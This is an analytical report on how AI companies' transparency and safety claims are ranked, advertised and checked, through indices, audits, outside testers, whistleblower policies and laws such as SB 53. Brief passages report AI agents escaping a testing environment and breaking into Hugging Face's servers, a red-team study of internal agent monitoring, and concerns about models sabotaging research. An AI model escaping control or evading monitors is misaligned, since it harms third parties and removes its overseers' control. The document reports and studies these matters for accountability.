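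In May 2025, Writer advertised three certificates showing that it met International Organization for Standardization (ISO) standards for security, privacy and the management of AI. Writer said the certificates validated "that trust is at the heart of Writer's approach". An outside firm, A-LIGN, carried out the audits. The certificates show that Writer has procedures that meet the standards, but an auditor can't certify that trust is at the heart of a company. Writer's latest score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index (FMTI) at the time was 56, slightly below average, which may be why the announcement left it out.

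The announcement contains some evidence that openness wins customers. A manager at Medisolv, a healthcare software company, said the company chose Writer partly for its commitment to transparency, including about how it trains its models. But Writer selected the quotation, and much of the information it describes is for customers' security and legal teams. In Stanford CRFM's *Writer Transparency Report*, Writer likewise refers readers to its trust page.

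No frontier developer appears to have made its grade from the Future of Life Institute (FLI) a selling point. A C+ is hard to advertise, but a company could quote its results selectively. Anthropic could truthfully say it ranked first in the AI Safety Index and omit both its C+ and its D+ for existential safety. OpenAI could quote FLI's statement that the company "now leads in Risk Assessment", although all three leading companies got a C+ in that domain.

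These companies also market their honesty and caution in other ways. xAI presents Grok as a truth-seeking model, a claim about model honesty that the company's joint last place in the FMTI neither supports nor refutes. Anthropic has built much of its reputation on safety, and regards that reputation as a business risk. In October 2026 it published its S-1, the document that an American company files before it sells shares to the public. The risks it lists include damage to the reputation of its chief executive, Dario Amodei, according to *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026). Another is that its position on safety might bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action", as quoted in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026). Lawyers put almost every conceivable risk into such a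 filing, so including a risk is little evidence of how large it is. But a reputation for safety can harm the company, which makes it a somewhat better signal than a slogan that carries no such risk.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz makes a different complaint about the same filing in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026). He argues that Anthropic plays down both the danger of AI and its own willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, because it wants to sound like a normal company. If he is right, Anthropic describes its priorities differently to investors than to the public. That would matter more for company honesty than any disclosure score, although some of the difference may come from the dry conventions of financial documents.

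Rivals have begun to attack each other's claims. In February 2026, Anthropic ran Super Bowl ads in which chatbots slipped product pitches into personal advice. Anthropic also promised that Claude would stay free of ads, while OpenAI was about to test them in ChatGPT. Sam Altman called the campaign "clearly dishonest" because OpenAI had promised to keep ads separate from the chatbot's answers. Anthropic's ads were obviously satire and did not name OpenAI, but most viewers who followed the industry would have known the target, and the ads showed something OpenAI had said it would not do.

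A month later, The Information reported that Amodei had told his staff that OpenAI's public account of its new contract with the Pentagon was "straight up lies". He later apologised for the tone of the message. OpenAI maintained that the contract contained real safeguards. Anyone can settle Altman's complaint by using ChatGPT and looking at the advertisements, but Amodei's depends on the full terms of the contract and on how the Pentagon applies them. On that question, most outsiders can only decide which man they find more believable.

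### A badge for 500 companies

Titles are even easier to advertise than scores. Cybernews, a commercial website that covers technology and reviews products, has ranked 500 AI companies from 36 countries on security, data privacy, organisational transparency and public perception. Electronic Specifier's *Which AI companies are most trustworthy?* reports that every company that scores at least 75 out of 100 receives the title "AI Trustworthiness Leader of 2026".

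The average company scored 90 for organisational transparency and 32 for security. Compare the Cloud's *Security Scores Average 32/100 as Cybernews Ranks 500 AI Companies on Trustworthiness* attributes the high transparency score largely to basic corporate information being public anyway. A measure on which the average is 90 can hardly distinguish good companies from bad ones, but it raises every company's total. Cybernews weights its four categories, but if they counted equally, a company with average transparency and security scores would become a leader by scoring 89 in each of the other two, even though customers might reasonably expect a leader in trustworthiness to score higher than 32 for security.

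The title is also fairly common in some groups. Makers of office and productivity software average 78, so the typical one is above the threshold. Companies with more than 5,000 employees average 82, while those with ten or fewer average 56. Larger companies may protect data better, but they also have more staff to write policies and more public information for a ranker to find.

Cybernews's most useful finding is that 63% of the companies do not clearly state whether they train their models on customers' data, and 65% do not clearly state how long they keep it. On training, 42% say nothing in their privacy policies and 21% are vague. Customers probably care far more about these two questions than about a company's registered address. The same companies averaged 90 for transparency because Cybernews counts such omissions under privacy.

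Google's Gemini came first of the 500, while Google scored 41 in the FMTI and a C in the FLI index. The three results are compatible because Cybernews looks at how a company presents itself to ordinary users. It also covers hundreds of small firms that the other two leave out. But a customer who saw only the badge would get a much better impression of Google than one who saw only the FMTI.

### How far a score resists transparency-washing

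The Cybernews averages show how transparency-washing could work: a company could publish its address, its management and a well-designed trust page, and earn a high mark for openness while disclosing nothing about its use of customers' data. The FMTI is harder to exploit in this way. Companies disclose most on three topics, which are release, acceptable use and safeguards for products built on the model. These topics have 18 indicators in total. IBM earned 17 of the 18 points, and Anthropic, Google, Writer and AI21 Labs earned 16 each. A company that published everything on these topics and nothing else would score 18 and rank next to Mistral.

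These points make up 18% of IBM's total score, 35% of Anthropic's, 39% of Google's and 64% of xAI's. A high share does not prove transparency-washing, since xAI has no good score to advertise and Google openly acknowledges what it withholds. The danger is in advertising a single category, as IBM's supporters did with its 100% results in 2024, because a company can choose the one where it gave up the least by disclosing.

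EleutherAI's objection that a checklist rewards paperwork applies here too, but a published usage policy helps customers even if the company wrote it for show. It becomes transparency washing when the company uses it to distract customers from something that would change their minds.

### Why a reputation can be worth exploiting

Joel Sobel's *A Theory of Credibility* (1985) explains why someone might work for years to be trusted and then lie. In his model, a decision-maker repeatedly takes advice from a person who may be a friend or an enemy, and finds out after each decision whether the advice was true. An enemy who lied every time would soon lose his influence, so he does better to tell the truth while little is at stake and be believed when a lie would gain him more. A double agent does this when he passes on accurate but minor secrets.

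Companies are rarely enemies of their customers, but their interests sometimes conflict, and a company can hope that a lie will go unnoticed. Suppose that being believed is worth 10 units a year to a company, and that it values each year's income at 90% of the previous year's. If it lost its customers' trust today, it would lose 9 next year, 8.1 the year after and so on, for a total of 90. If one lie would gain it 30, lying benefits the company on average when the chance of being caught is 20%, because the expected loss is 18, but not when the chance is 50% and the expected loss is 45.

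In general, suppose trust is worth *v* a year to a company, the discount factor is *d*, a lie gains the company *g*, and the chance of being caught is *p*. Lying is profitable when *g* is greater than *p* × *dv*/(1 − *d*). In the example, the company stops lying once the chance of being caught exceeds one in three.

A ranking can change three of these numbers. It may raise the value of trust, because a good score attracts more customers. It may raise the gain from lying, either because more customers means more people who believe the lie or because the lie itself would improve the score. It may also make detection more or less likely. The table is based on the assumption that a ranking raises the value of trust from 10 to 15 a year.

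| Situation | Cost of losing trust | Gain from the lie | Lying stops paying when the chance of being caught exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ranking | 90 | 30 | 33% |
| Trust becomes more valuable, the lie does not | 135 | 30 | 22% |
| Both rise by half | 135 | 45 | 33% |
| The gain from lying doubles | 135 | 60 | 44% |

A more valuable reputation therefore deters lying only if the gain from lying grows by a smaller proportion, or if detection improves. Even in the best case in the table, a company with a 20% chance of being caught would still lie, because it would gain 30 and expect to lose 27. Raising that chance to 25% would deter it.

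A company must also value its future income enough for the loss of customers' trust to deter it from lying. A start-up that doubts it will survive might value next year's income at only half of this year's. Losing its customers' trust would then cost it just 10, so a lie that earned it 30 would be profitable even if it were certain to be exposed.

In Sobel's model, a friend and a patient enemy behave identically while the stakes are low, so readers can't tell them apart from a record of honest disclosures made in that period. A company's terms of use and change logs are low-stakes, unlike the results of a dangerous-capability test just before a launch that would bring in billions. Honesty about low-stakes matters is therefore weak evidence of what a company would do when honesty could lose it a lot of money, though this doesn't mean that companies with good scores are planning to deceive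 anyone.

### Nursing homes that counted their own nurses

American nursing homes had a valuable score and little risk of being caught misreporting the data behind it. Since 2008 the federal government has rated each home from one to five stars. Inspectors supplied part of the rating, but for years homes reported their own staffing on a form covering the two weeks before the annual inspection. Officials rarely checked the form. Katie Thomas reported in *The New York Times* in 2014 that nearly two thirds of the homes on a federal watch list for poor quality had four or five stars for staffing and quality statistics, which the homes largely reported themselves.

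In April 2018 the government began using payroll records to measure staffing at nursing homes. Jordan Rau of Kaiser Health News compared the new figures with the old ones for more than 14,000 homes. Staffing was lower in the new figures for seven in ten homes, and the average fall was 12%. That July the government cut the staffing rating of almost 1,400 homes, about one in 11, to one star because they had too few registered nurses or had not supplied records showing they had enough.

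Lying accounts for an unknown part of the gap. A home could bring in extra nurses for the two weeks covered by the form and report them truthfully. In *Health Affairs* in 2019, Fangli Geng, David Stevenson and David Grabowski showed that staffing rose around inspections and fell afterwards. A home that temporarily added staff in this way would have misled families without reporting a false number, and checking the form alone would not have caught it.

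AI companies report most of their FMTI answers in the same way, but they have less reason to exaggerate. A nursing home earned more stars by claiming more nurses, whereas a developer earns one point for disclosing the size of its training data, whether it reports one trillion tokens or 20 trillion. A company may still be tempted to invent an answer when it has none, or to hide an embarrassing practice. The FLI index is more like the nursing-home ratings, because its reviewers reward better conduct and rely on companies' descriptions of that conduct.

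### How China kept its place in Doing Business

The people who compile a ranking can also distort it. The World Bank's annual *Doing Business* report ranked 190 countries by how easy their rules made it to run a company, and governments competed for higher places. In the draft of the 2018 edition, China had fallen from 78th place to 85th. The bank was then negotiating with its member countries, including China, for more capital. Staff reviewed China's data and changed several entries, and the published report ranked China 78th again.

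WilmerHale, a law firm the bank hired to investigate, described these events in September 2021. It found that aides to the bank's president, Jim Yong Kim, and its chief executive, Kristalina Georgieva, had pressured the staff. Georgieva, who by then led the International Monetary Fund, rejected the findings, and the fund's board kept her in her post. WilmerHale also found that staff had altered Saudi Arabia's data for the 2020 edition, so that it replaced Jordan as the most improved country. Saudi Arabia was paying the bank for advice at the time. The bank abolished the report the day it released the findings.

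The changes were small, and the bank's own correction moved Saudi Arabia by only one place, from 62nd to 63rd. But China's seven-place difference mattered a great deal to its government, and to officials who needed that government's support, even though business conditions in China were the same in both versions. An AI ranking has the same weakness when companies' scores are close, as those of Google, Amazon and OpenAI are in the FMTI.

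There is no sign that anyone has altered the scores in an AI ranking, though the main publishers all have interests of their own. Outsiders could notice a change more easily in some rankings than in others. The FMTI team and SaferAI publish a reason for each score, so readers could check for favouritism by comparing companies. The Future of Life Institute publishes averages of confidential grades, so outsiders might learn of an altered grade only if a reviewer or a member of staff reported it, as happened at the World Bank.

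### Whether boasting binds a company

A company that boasts of its score gives its critics a standard to hold it to, which is a good reply to much of this criticism. After calling Granite the world's most transparent model, IBM would look foolish if its next score were 50, and its competitors' sales teams would tell customers. In the model above, the boast makes losing trust more damaging. It may also improve detection, since journalists and rivals pay more attention to a company that has praised itself.

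IBM's record fits this argument, though one company is not enough to settle it. IBM advertised a fairly ordinary score in 2024, then raised it by 31 points while most other companies' scores fell. But it may have wanted a better score for commercial reasons anyway, and its staff say that openness was part of the plan from the start, so the advertising may have resulted from IBM's commitment to openness rather than caused it.

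Visibility also has limits as a restraint. Because the pledges to pause were public, Axios could report in July 2026 that leading companies had weakened them. The companies had known their retreat would be visible and weakened the pledges anyway. Being seen to retreat did them less harm than they expected from keeping the pledges.

A company can avoid being held to a past ranking more easily than to a pledge. IBM could decline to take part next year, as Microsoft did, and still truthfully say that it "has achieved the top ranking". If its score fell, it could blame the changes to the questions, since only nine of the 100 stayed the same in 2025. The FMTI team could address both problems by keeping more questions the same from year to year and by writing its own report on any former participant that withdraws.

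IBM promises to protect customers who use Granite on watsonx, its AI platform, against copyright claims. Under Grossman's theory of warranties, buyers should take this seriously because such a promise is cheaper for a company with clean data than for one without. Unlike IBM's 95 points, the promise would cost the company money if its account of the training data turned out to be wrong.

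## How a company's claims can be checked

A company that skips some models, or finishes its tests a week after launch, could still publish the sentence "We test every model for dangerous abilities before release." A ranking based on companies' documents would give it the same point as a company whose claim is true.

### Four levels of evidence

The weakest evidence is a company's own statement that nobody has checked. A written statement still has some value, because employees, journalists and courts can later hold the company to it.

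The evidence is stronger if the company publishes its results. Readers can then see which tests it ran and judge whether the results support its conclusions, as Stein-Perlman did for three developers. But a company that publishes results for some models has not shown that it tested them all. The model that customers use may also differ from the one the company tested. Google DeepMind told the Future of Life Institute that it had made "very minor fine-tuning changes" (a little extra training) to Gemini 3.1 Pro after testing it. The changes were probably harmless, but the company said it had not mentioned them in the summary on the model card.

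Outsiders can reproduce the results if the company also releases its test questions and code. If they get very different scores, something is wrong with the company's figures. But matching scores after launch don't prove that the company ran the tests before launch. The most important tests are also the hardest to reproduce. For example, a company has good reason not to publish detailed questions about biological weapons. Even if it did, the public version of the model might refuse to answer them, so outsiders would measure how often it refuses rather than its capabilities.

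The strongest evidence comes from an outsider with access to the company's records. That person could compare a full list of models with dated test logs and find any that the company tested late or not at all. In *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (October 2026), METR reported gaps that it had found through its access and that public documents had not shown.

### A ranking that marks verified points

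Two invented companies, Alder and Birch, have 60 and 50 points in a disclosure ranking. The table shows how many points each would keep if the ranking required better evidence.

| Evidence required for a point | Alder | Birch |
|---|---|---|
| The company's statement | 60 | 50 |
| Published results or documents | 35 | 40 |
| Results that outsiders can reproduce | 12 | 25 |
| Confirmation by an outsider with inside access | 4 | 15 |

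Alder leads by ten points in the ordinary ranking, but Birch overtakes it once a point requires published evidence. At the strictest level, Alder has about a quarter as many points as Birch. Alder didn't necessarily lie about its other 56 points. It may be a small company that can't afford an auditor, or it may have disclosed things that nobody has checked.

For that reason, a ranking should probably show the verified points next to the total rather than instead of it. Alder's entry might read "60, of which 4 verified". Alder already allows outsiders to check eight more points by reproducing them, and if they reproduced five of those, its verified count would rise to nine.

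The FMTI team already publishes a reason for each score, so it could add such a label to every point. Some labels would take seconds to assign, since anyone can see whether a company has published its terms of use. For others, the team would have to ask who checked the answer and what that person could see. An invented answer might still earn a point, but getting it marked as verified would be much harder.

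Companies could exploit this too, by paying auditors to confirm harmless facts such as the number of languages a model supports. The team could prevent that by naming in advance the indicators that most need verification, such as the overlap between training data and test questions.

### Who tests the models, and on what terms

The Future of Life Institute looks for two kinds of outside scrutiny before a model's release: tests that outsiders run themselves and outside reviews of the company's own tests. For the flagship models in its summer 2026 index, the institute found outside testing at four of the nine companies and no mention of outside review at any of them. Outside testers can discover that a model is dangerous, but they don't learn whether the company tested all its other models, so nobody has publicly confirmed the claim at the start of this section for any of the nine companies.

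The table gives the terms of the outside testing, mostly as the companies reported them.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main testers | UK AI Security Institute | US and UK government institutes, Apollo Research, Irregular, SecureBio | Apollo Research, Dreadnode, Vaultis | Apollo Research, Irregular, Scale AI, SecureBio and others |
| Payment | Not stated | Offered to all; some decline | Yes | Not stated |
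| Fullest access | Unreleased versions, one with its full written reasoning | A version without filters or training to refuse | A version without the relevant filters | A version without filters or training to refuse |
| Longest access | Not stated | Two to three weeks | Two to three weeks | Not stated |
| Publication of findings | By testers, after company review | Varies; findings from before release need approval | In a summary by Google DeepMind | In a summary by Meta |

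In its latest survey, the institute asked companies to describe their financial, governance and commercial ties to each tester. Only OpenAI answered for each one. It said that the two government institutes and METR have no financial ties to it and don't depend on it commercially. For Apollo Research, Irregular and SecureBio, it ruled out only governance ties. OpenAI also gives testers free access to its models, but doesn't count this as a financial incentive because they use the access mainly for the tests. Google DeepMind said that it checks testers' independence and never makes payment conditional on their conclusions. Anthropic and Meta gave no information on such ties.

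OpenAI's answer makes its testers look less independent than those of companies that said nothing. This is unfair to OpenAI, because other companies use some of the same firms. Payment alone is not a sign of bias, since someone has to pay skilled testers. The bigger problem is that the company chooses the tester and can choose a different one next time. Apollo Research tested models for three of the four companies, which makes it less dependent on each of them, but it still depends on the goodwill of a very small industry.

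Developers also have a lot of control over what testers publish. OpenAI's testers can publish freely on a model that is already public, but a confidentiality agreement covers what they learned before release. Google DeepMind has the final say over what appears in its model cards. Companies need some of this control because a test report can contain trade secrets or instructions for an attack, but a company could also use it to remove an embarrassing finding without readers knowing. METR addressed this in one report by stating that OpenAI's review had not led it to change its conclusions or tone. A company could also promise in advance to publish a tester's report in full, but no company chose that option in the survey.

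Outside tests done "before release" may still finish after a company's own staff have started using the model. OpenAI said outsiders finished their tests only after it had deployed the model broadly among its staff, while Meta said its outside tests came first. The order matters if a model could do damage inside the company, for example by sabotaging research. OpenAI told the institute that internal use becomes a risk as models get better at hacking.

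The EU code of practice sets more demanding terms. Signatories must have qualified independent evaluators assess their models for the most serious risks, and must give them enough time, computing power and information, and access to the model versions with the fewest safeguards. Signatories may not store or analyse the evaluators' test runs without permission. A company can skip the outside assessment if it has shown that the model is as safe as an earlier one, or if it can't find an evaluator after reasonable efforts. Because there are so few qualified evaluators, companies may be able to use the second exception often.

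### Compulsory audits

Illinois is the first American state to require outside audits of AI developers. The governor signed the law on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). From 2028, each large developer must hire an auditor every year to check whether it has followed its own safety framework. The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other. The developer pays the auditor, but it can't make the fee depend on the result.

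The auditor can see unredacted documents and anything else reasonably necessary, but according to the law-firm blog WSGR Data Advisor, the developer may impose security and confidentiality rules. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The state can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation of the law and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

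If a company's framework promises tests before every release, such an auditor could compare the test dates with the release dates. But the company still picks the auditor, and a vague framework contains fewer commitments that a company could break. SaferAI rates how demanding a framework is, and the Illinois auditors will assess whether the company follows it, so a ranking that combined the two would be more informative than either alone.

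An earlier draft of California's AI safety law, SB 53, would have required audits starting in 2030, a delay meant to give what an analysis for the California Assembly called a "nascent industry" of AI auditors time to grow. The final law does not require them. PYMNTS's *California Bill Would Put Safety Auditors Inside AI Labs* (2026) reports that legislators returned to the idea in December 2026 with a bill to station independent safety auditors inside the leading companies. An auditor working there all year could see much more than a tester who has three weeks, but might also grow close to the people under review.

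### Employees as a check

Employees already have inside access, and a company can't choose which of them will notice a false claim. The Future of Life Institute scores companies' whistleblowing policies on 29 criteria, each from 0 to 10, using public documents and survey answers. The table shows some of the results for the four companies with the best policies. None of the other five averaged more than 1.

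| Provision | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all 29 | 5.7 | 5.4 | 5.6 | 4.7 |
| Protects reports that the company deceived evaluators, regulators or the public | 10 | 2 | 10 | 10 |
| Protects going to the media if other channels fail | 0 | 5 | 10 | 0 |
| States that confidentiality and non-disparagement agreements do not prevent safety reports | 9 | 7 | 9 | 0 |
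| Tells the employee the outcome within three months | 0 | 10 | 2 | 0 |
| Has outside certification of the system | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A zero can mean that the institute found no information. OpenAI's low score for reports of deception fits its own survey answers. It ticked four of the five kinds of concern, leaving out only the one about misleading outsiders or saying one thing in public and doing another internally. The gap in its policy may be smaller than it looks, because the policy covers violations of the law, and some misleading statements about AI risk are now illegal in California. The last row is more worrying because no company has had outsiders certify that its system works, and none publishes adequate figures on how it handles reports, so the policies are also self-reported claims.

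On 9 October 2026, OpenAI said that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026), an Associated Press report, includes both sides' accounts. OpenAI said that an investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but it did not say what the three had shared.

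Korbak said he was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR. OpenAI had brought in METR to investigate a July incident in which a group of its AI agents escaped from a testing environment and broke into Hugging Face's servers. Korbak said that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems open to monitoring. In a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, the researchers said he had taken care to remove sensitive details from what he shared. He believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests. The researchers also wrote that they feared the way OpenAI had communicated about the dismissals would discourage open disagreement.

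These accounts don't flatly contradict each other. Korbak could have had permission to talk to METR and still have passed on something he shouldn't have, or OpenAI could have used a minor breach to get rid of people it found inconvenient. An outsider would need to see the messages and the rules to decide, but OpenAI may be unable to publish them without exposing the information it says it was protecting. Whoever is right, employees who deal with outside evaluators now have a reason to tell those evaluators less.

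SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, protects some employees who report safety concerns. According to AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an unofficial copy of the text, the law covers only employees whose work is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents. They can report a catastrophic danger, or a violation of the law's rules for developers, to the state's attorney general, federal authorities, or certain people inside the company. The protection does not extend to reports made to journalists or outside evaluators such as METR. If an employee shows in court that a protected report contributed to their punishment, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have acted the same way without the report.

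Legislators removed contractors from these protections late in the process, and critics thought the result was too weak, as Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*. The title's "illusion" is a little strong, because other employees can still use California's older whistleblower law. But someone unsure which law applies may keep quiet.

### Legal duties to tell the truth

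SB 53 also makes some false statements illegal. A developer of the most advanced models may not make a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from those models or about how it manages that risk. If the developer has more than $500 million in annual revenue, it also may not mislead people about whether it follows its safety framework. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model that helps with weapons of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without real human supervision, or escapes control.

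This leaves out most of what the FMTI covers, including training data, energy use and labour. The law also applies only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. IBM's reported total for Granite 3.0 8B is about 1/177 of that threshold, so the law doesn't cover IBM's claims about that model.

A company can defend a false statement by showing both that it made the statement in good faith and that the statement was "reasonable under the circumstances". Only the attorney general can sue, and only large developers face the penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The smallest company in that group earns $1 million in about 18 hours. Legislators had planned a maximum of $10 million and no good-faith exception, according to a later analysis for the California Assembly.

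The first known complaint came in February 2026. OpenAI had classified a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, as a "high" cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project argued that the company's framework therefore required extra safeguards against deception and sabotage by the model, which OpenAI had not applied. According to *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026), OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if the model could also work independently for long periods, and that its tests had not shown this ability. OpenAI conceded that the wording was ambiguous and that it had no definitive test for this ability. The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and no public enforcement action seems to have followed.

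If the case reached court, the ambiguity would probably help OpenAI, since a company can more easily show that it acted reasonably when its framework allows two readings. Vague wording can therefore protect a company under SB 53, even though SaferAI deducts points for it.

Another limit of SB 53 is that it did not cover the Hugging Face break-in, as Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*. The law's definitions suggest this is because developers must report a loss of control only if it causes death or injury or meets another of the law's tests, such as the billion-dollar threshold.

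The advocacy group ARI argues in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the state has no systematic way to find violations, so enforcement will depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. A commenter on the LessWrong post *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* worries that companies will avoid the risk of making a misleading statement by not talking about catastrophic risk at all. The law partly prevents this by requiring large developers to publish a framework and to summarise their risk assessments when they release a model. It doesn't require executives to speak frankly in interviews, though the good-faith exception should protect those who do.

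The SB 53 rule that probably does the most for honesty is a less prominent one, which requires a large developer that materially changes its framework to publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Quiet revisions like xAI's in August 2025, before the law took effect, would now be risky. Anthropic's openness in February 2026 is also a little less impressive, because the law probably required the company to explain why it was dropping its pledge to pause.

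*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report by the think tank AEI, describes New York's RAISE Act as similar to California's law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025. Her office announced that developers would have 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days in California, and that the state could sue them for false statements. The possible fines are $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

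Penalties in Europe are much larger. Under Article 101 of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can fine a developer of general-purpose models up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for supplying incorrect or misleading information in response to a request. That gives companies a strong reason to tell the Commission the truth, but the rule doesn't cover their public statements.

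Consumer-protection laws apply to a much wider range of public claims. On 1 June 2026, Florida sued OpenAI and Sam Altman, partly under its law against deceptive trade practices. The state alleges that the company hid serious risks of ChatGPT and suppressed internal warnings (Florida Attorney General, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*). It is asking for up to $10,000 per violation (PPC Land, *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks*, 2026). At that maximum, 100 violations would match the largest penalty for one violation of SB 53.

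The claims in the Florida Attorney General's complaint are accusations. The Attorney General claims personal knowledge of OpenAI's public statements, but makes every other allegation only "upon information and belief". Researchers who try to measure company honesty also have little direct knowledge beyond public statements, but unlike them, a court can order a company to hand over its internal records.

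### Reports that only regulators see

Some of the best evidence about AI companies is confidential by law. Under SB 53, large developers must report serious safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services and regularly send it a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risks from models they use internally. The public can't use records requests to obtain these documents or the reports that protected employees make to the state. From 2027, the office will publish a yearly report on incidents, but it will combine the figures and omit company names, so rankers couldn't use it to compare companies. Government institutes that test models also keep some of their findings private.

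Partnership on AI warns that voluntary commitments and recent laws increasingly direct disclosure to private channels, and that private disclosure alone can't create public trust. Some of the secrecy is justified, because a company may describe a security failure more fully if rivals and potential attackers won't read the description. But a developer that tells regulators everything and the public little will get a poor transparency score, and one that publishes a lot may score well even if it withholds an incident from regulators.

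Rankers could reduce this problem without seeing the documents. They could ask each company to let the regulator confirm that the company had filed its reports on time, and then mark only that fact as verified.
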